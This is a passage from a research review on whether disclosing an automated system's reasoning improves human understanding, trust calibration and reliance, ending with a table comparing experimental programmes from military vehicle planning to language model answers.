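Their proposed explanation is plausible. Someone who sees an AI's reasons and then learns the correct answer can work out which kinds of reasons go with mistakes. Without the answer, a persuasive reason for a wrong prediction looks the same as a good one. Jones and colleagues' experiments with consistently wrong assistants fit this account.

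But the evidence is limited. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and their average could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the papers tested the same task with and without feedback. Experiments that provide feedback may also use tasks that people can learn, or differ in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked, one at a time, the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had coded, and the direction of the results held. They agree that only experiments that vary feedback directly can show cause and effect.

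If they are right, the Australian vehicle experiments, which gave feedback after every mission, may overstate how much a fuller display would help a military planner who has to wait weeks to learn the outcome.

### Calibration and the separate programmes

None of these syntheses establishes whether disclosure brings people's trust closer to how trustworthy the machine is. Van de Merwe and colleagues left trust out, Rajabiyazdi had not yet examined it, and Haag analysed only performance, as did Vaccaro and colleagues. According to Rajabiyazdi, Sargent and colleagues did cover trust, but an average rise in trust would not show better calibration. Patton and Wickens pooled results on how trust relates to reliance, a later step than the effect of disclosure on trust. So far, very few experiments test calibration directly enough to be worth pooling.

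The table below compares the main experimental programmes. The numbers refer to the links of the causal chain, as before: disclosure to understanding (1), understanding to calibrated trust (2), calibrated trust to appropriate reliance (3), and appropriate reliance to team performance (4). "Overall" means the researchers compared decisions or performance under different displays without isolating the individual links.

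| Programme | Participants | Task | Control condition | Links tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, vehicle planning | College students in the first experiment | Accept or reject a recommended plan | Plan without reasons in the first experiment; reasons already shown in its repetition | Overall | Better decisions with fuller displays; mixed results for trust |
| US Army, supply robot | People who only monitored the robot | Follow the robot's state and watch for threats | Basic display that already gave some reasoning | 1 | Forecasts improved understanding; reasons alone did not |
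| US Army, convoy | 60 people in each of two experiments | Accept or refuse detours | Recommendation only | Overall | Reasons helped in one experiment; adding the report's age removed most of the gain |
| Nuclear control rooms | Licensed operators | Run a simulated plant, or supervise an agent that ran it | Displays with less about the automation | Overall; 1 by self-rating | Benefits with component-level automation; fewer deviations noticed with the plant-wide agent |
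| Australian vehicle choice | Mostly students | Accept or reject a recommended vehicle | Sparser display | Overall; 2 in one experiment | More good advice accepted, but usually no more bad advice rejected; no detectable gain in calibrated trust |
| Aircraft icing | 30 instructor pilots | Fly approaches with a decision aid | Overall reliability only | Overall; 1 | Fewer stalls and better estimates of the aid's accuracy |
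| Ship steering, confidence ratings | 56 students | Follow or ignore advice on turning | Advice without ratings | Overall; 3 by correlation | No benefit; trust and reliance only weakly related |
| Drone photographs | 161 students | Accept or check labels on vehicles | No information about each drone's accuracy | 2; 3 and 4 together | Trust matched accuracy better; performance improved only slightly |
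| Snow forecasts | 208 and 163 people | Advise a school on closing | Forecast without raw data | 2 and 3 | Trust rose, but people did not follow the forecasts more |
| Pothole inspection | 116 people in the analysis | Use a drone or inspect photographs | No warning cue | Overall | A written warning moved people away from a failing drone |
| Hydraulic maintenance | 24 engineering students | Judge the condition of a part | No display without reasons among those listed | Overall | No evidence of a benefit |
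| Income predictions | 272 people | Judge whether someone earns over $80,000 | AI's prediction only | Overall | Confidence changed which advice people followed; no overall gain in catching errors |
| Language model answers | 308 people | Answer factual questions | Answer without explanation or sources | Overall | Explanations increased agreement; sources improved decisions slightly |
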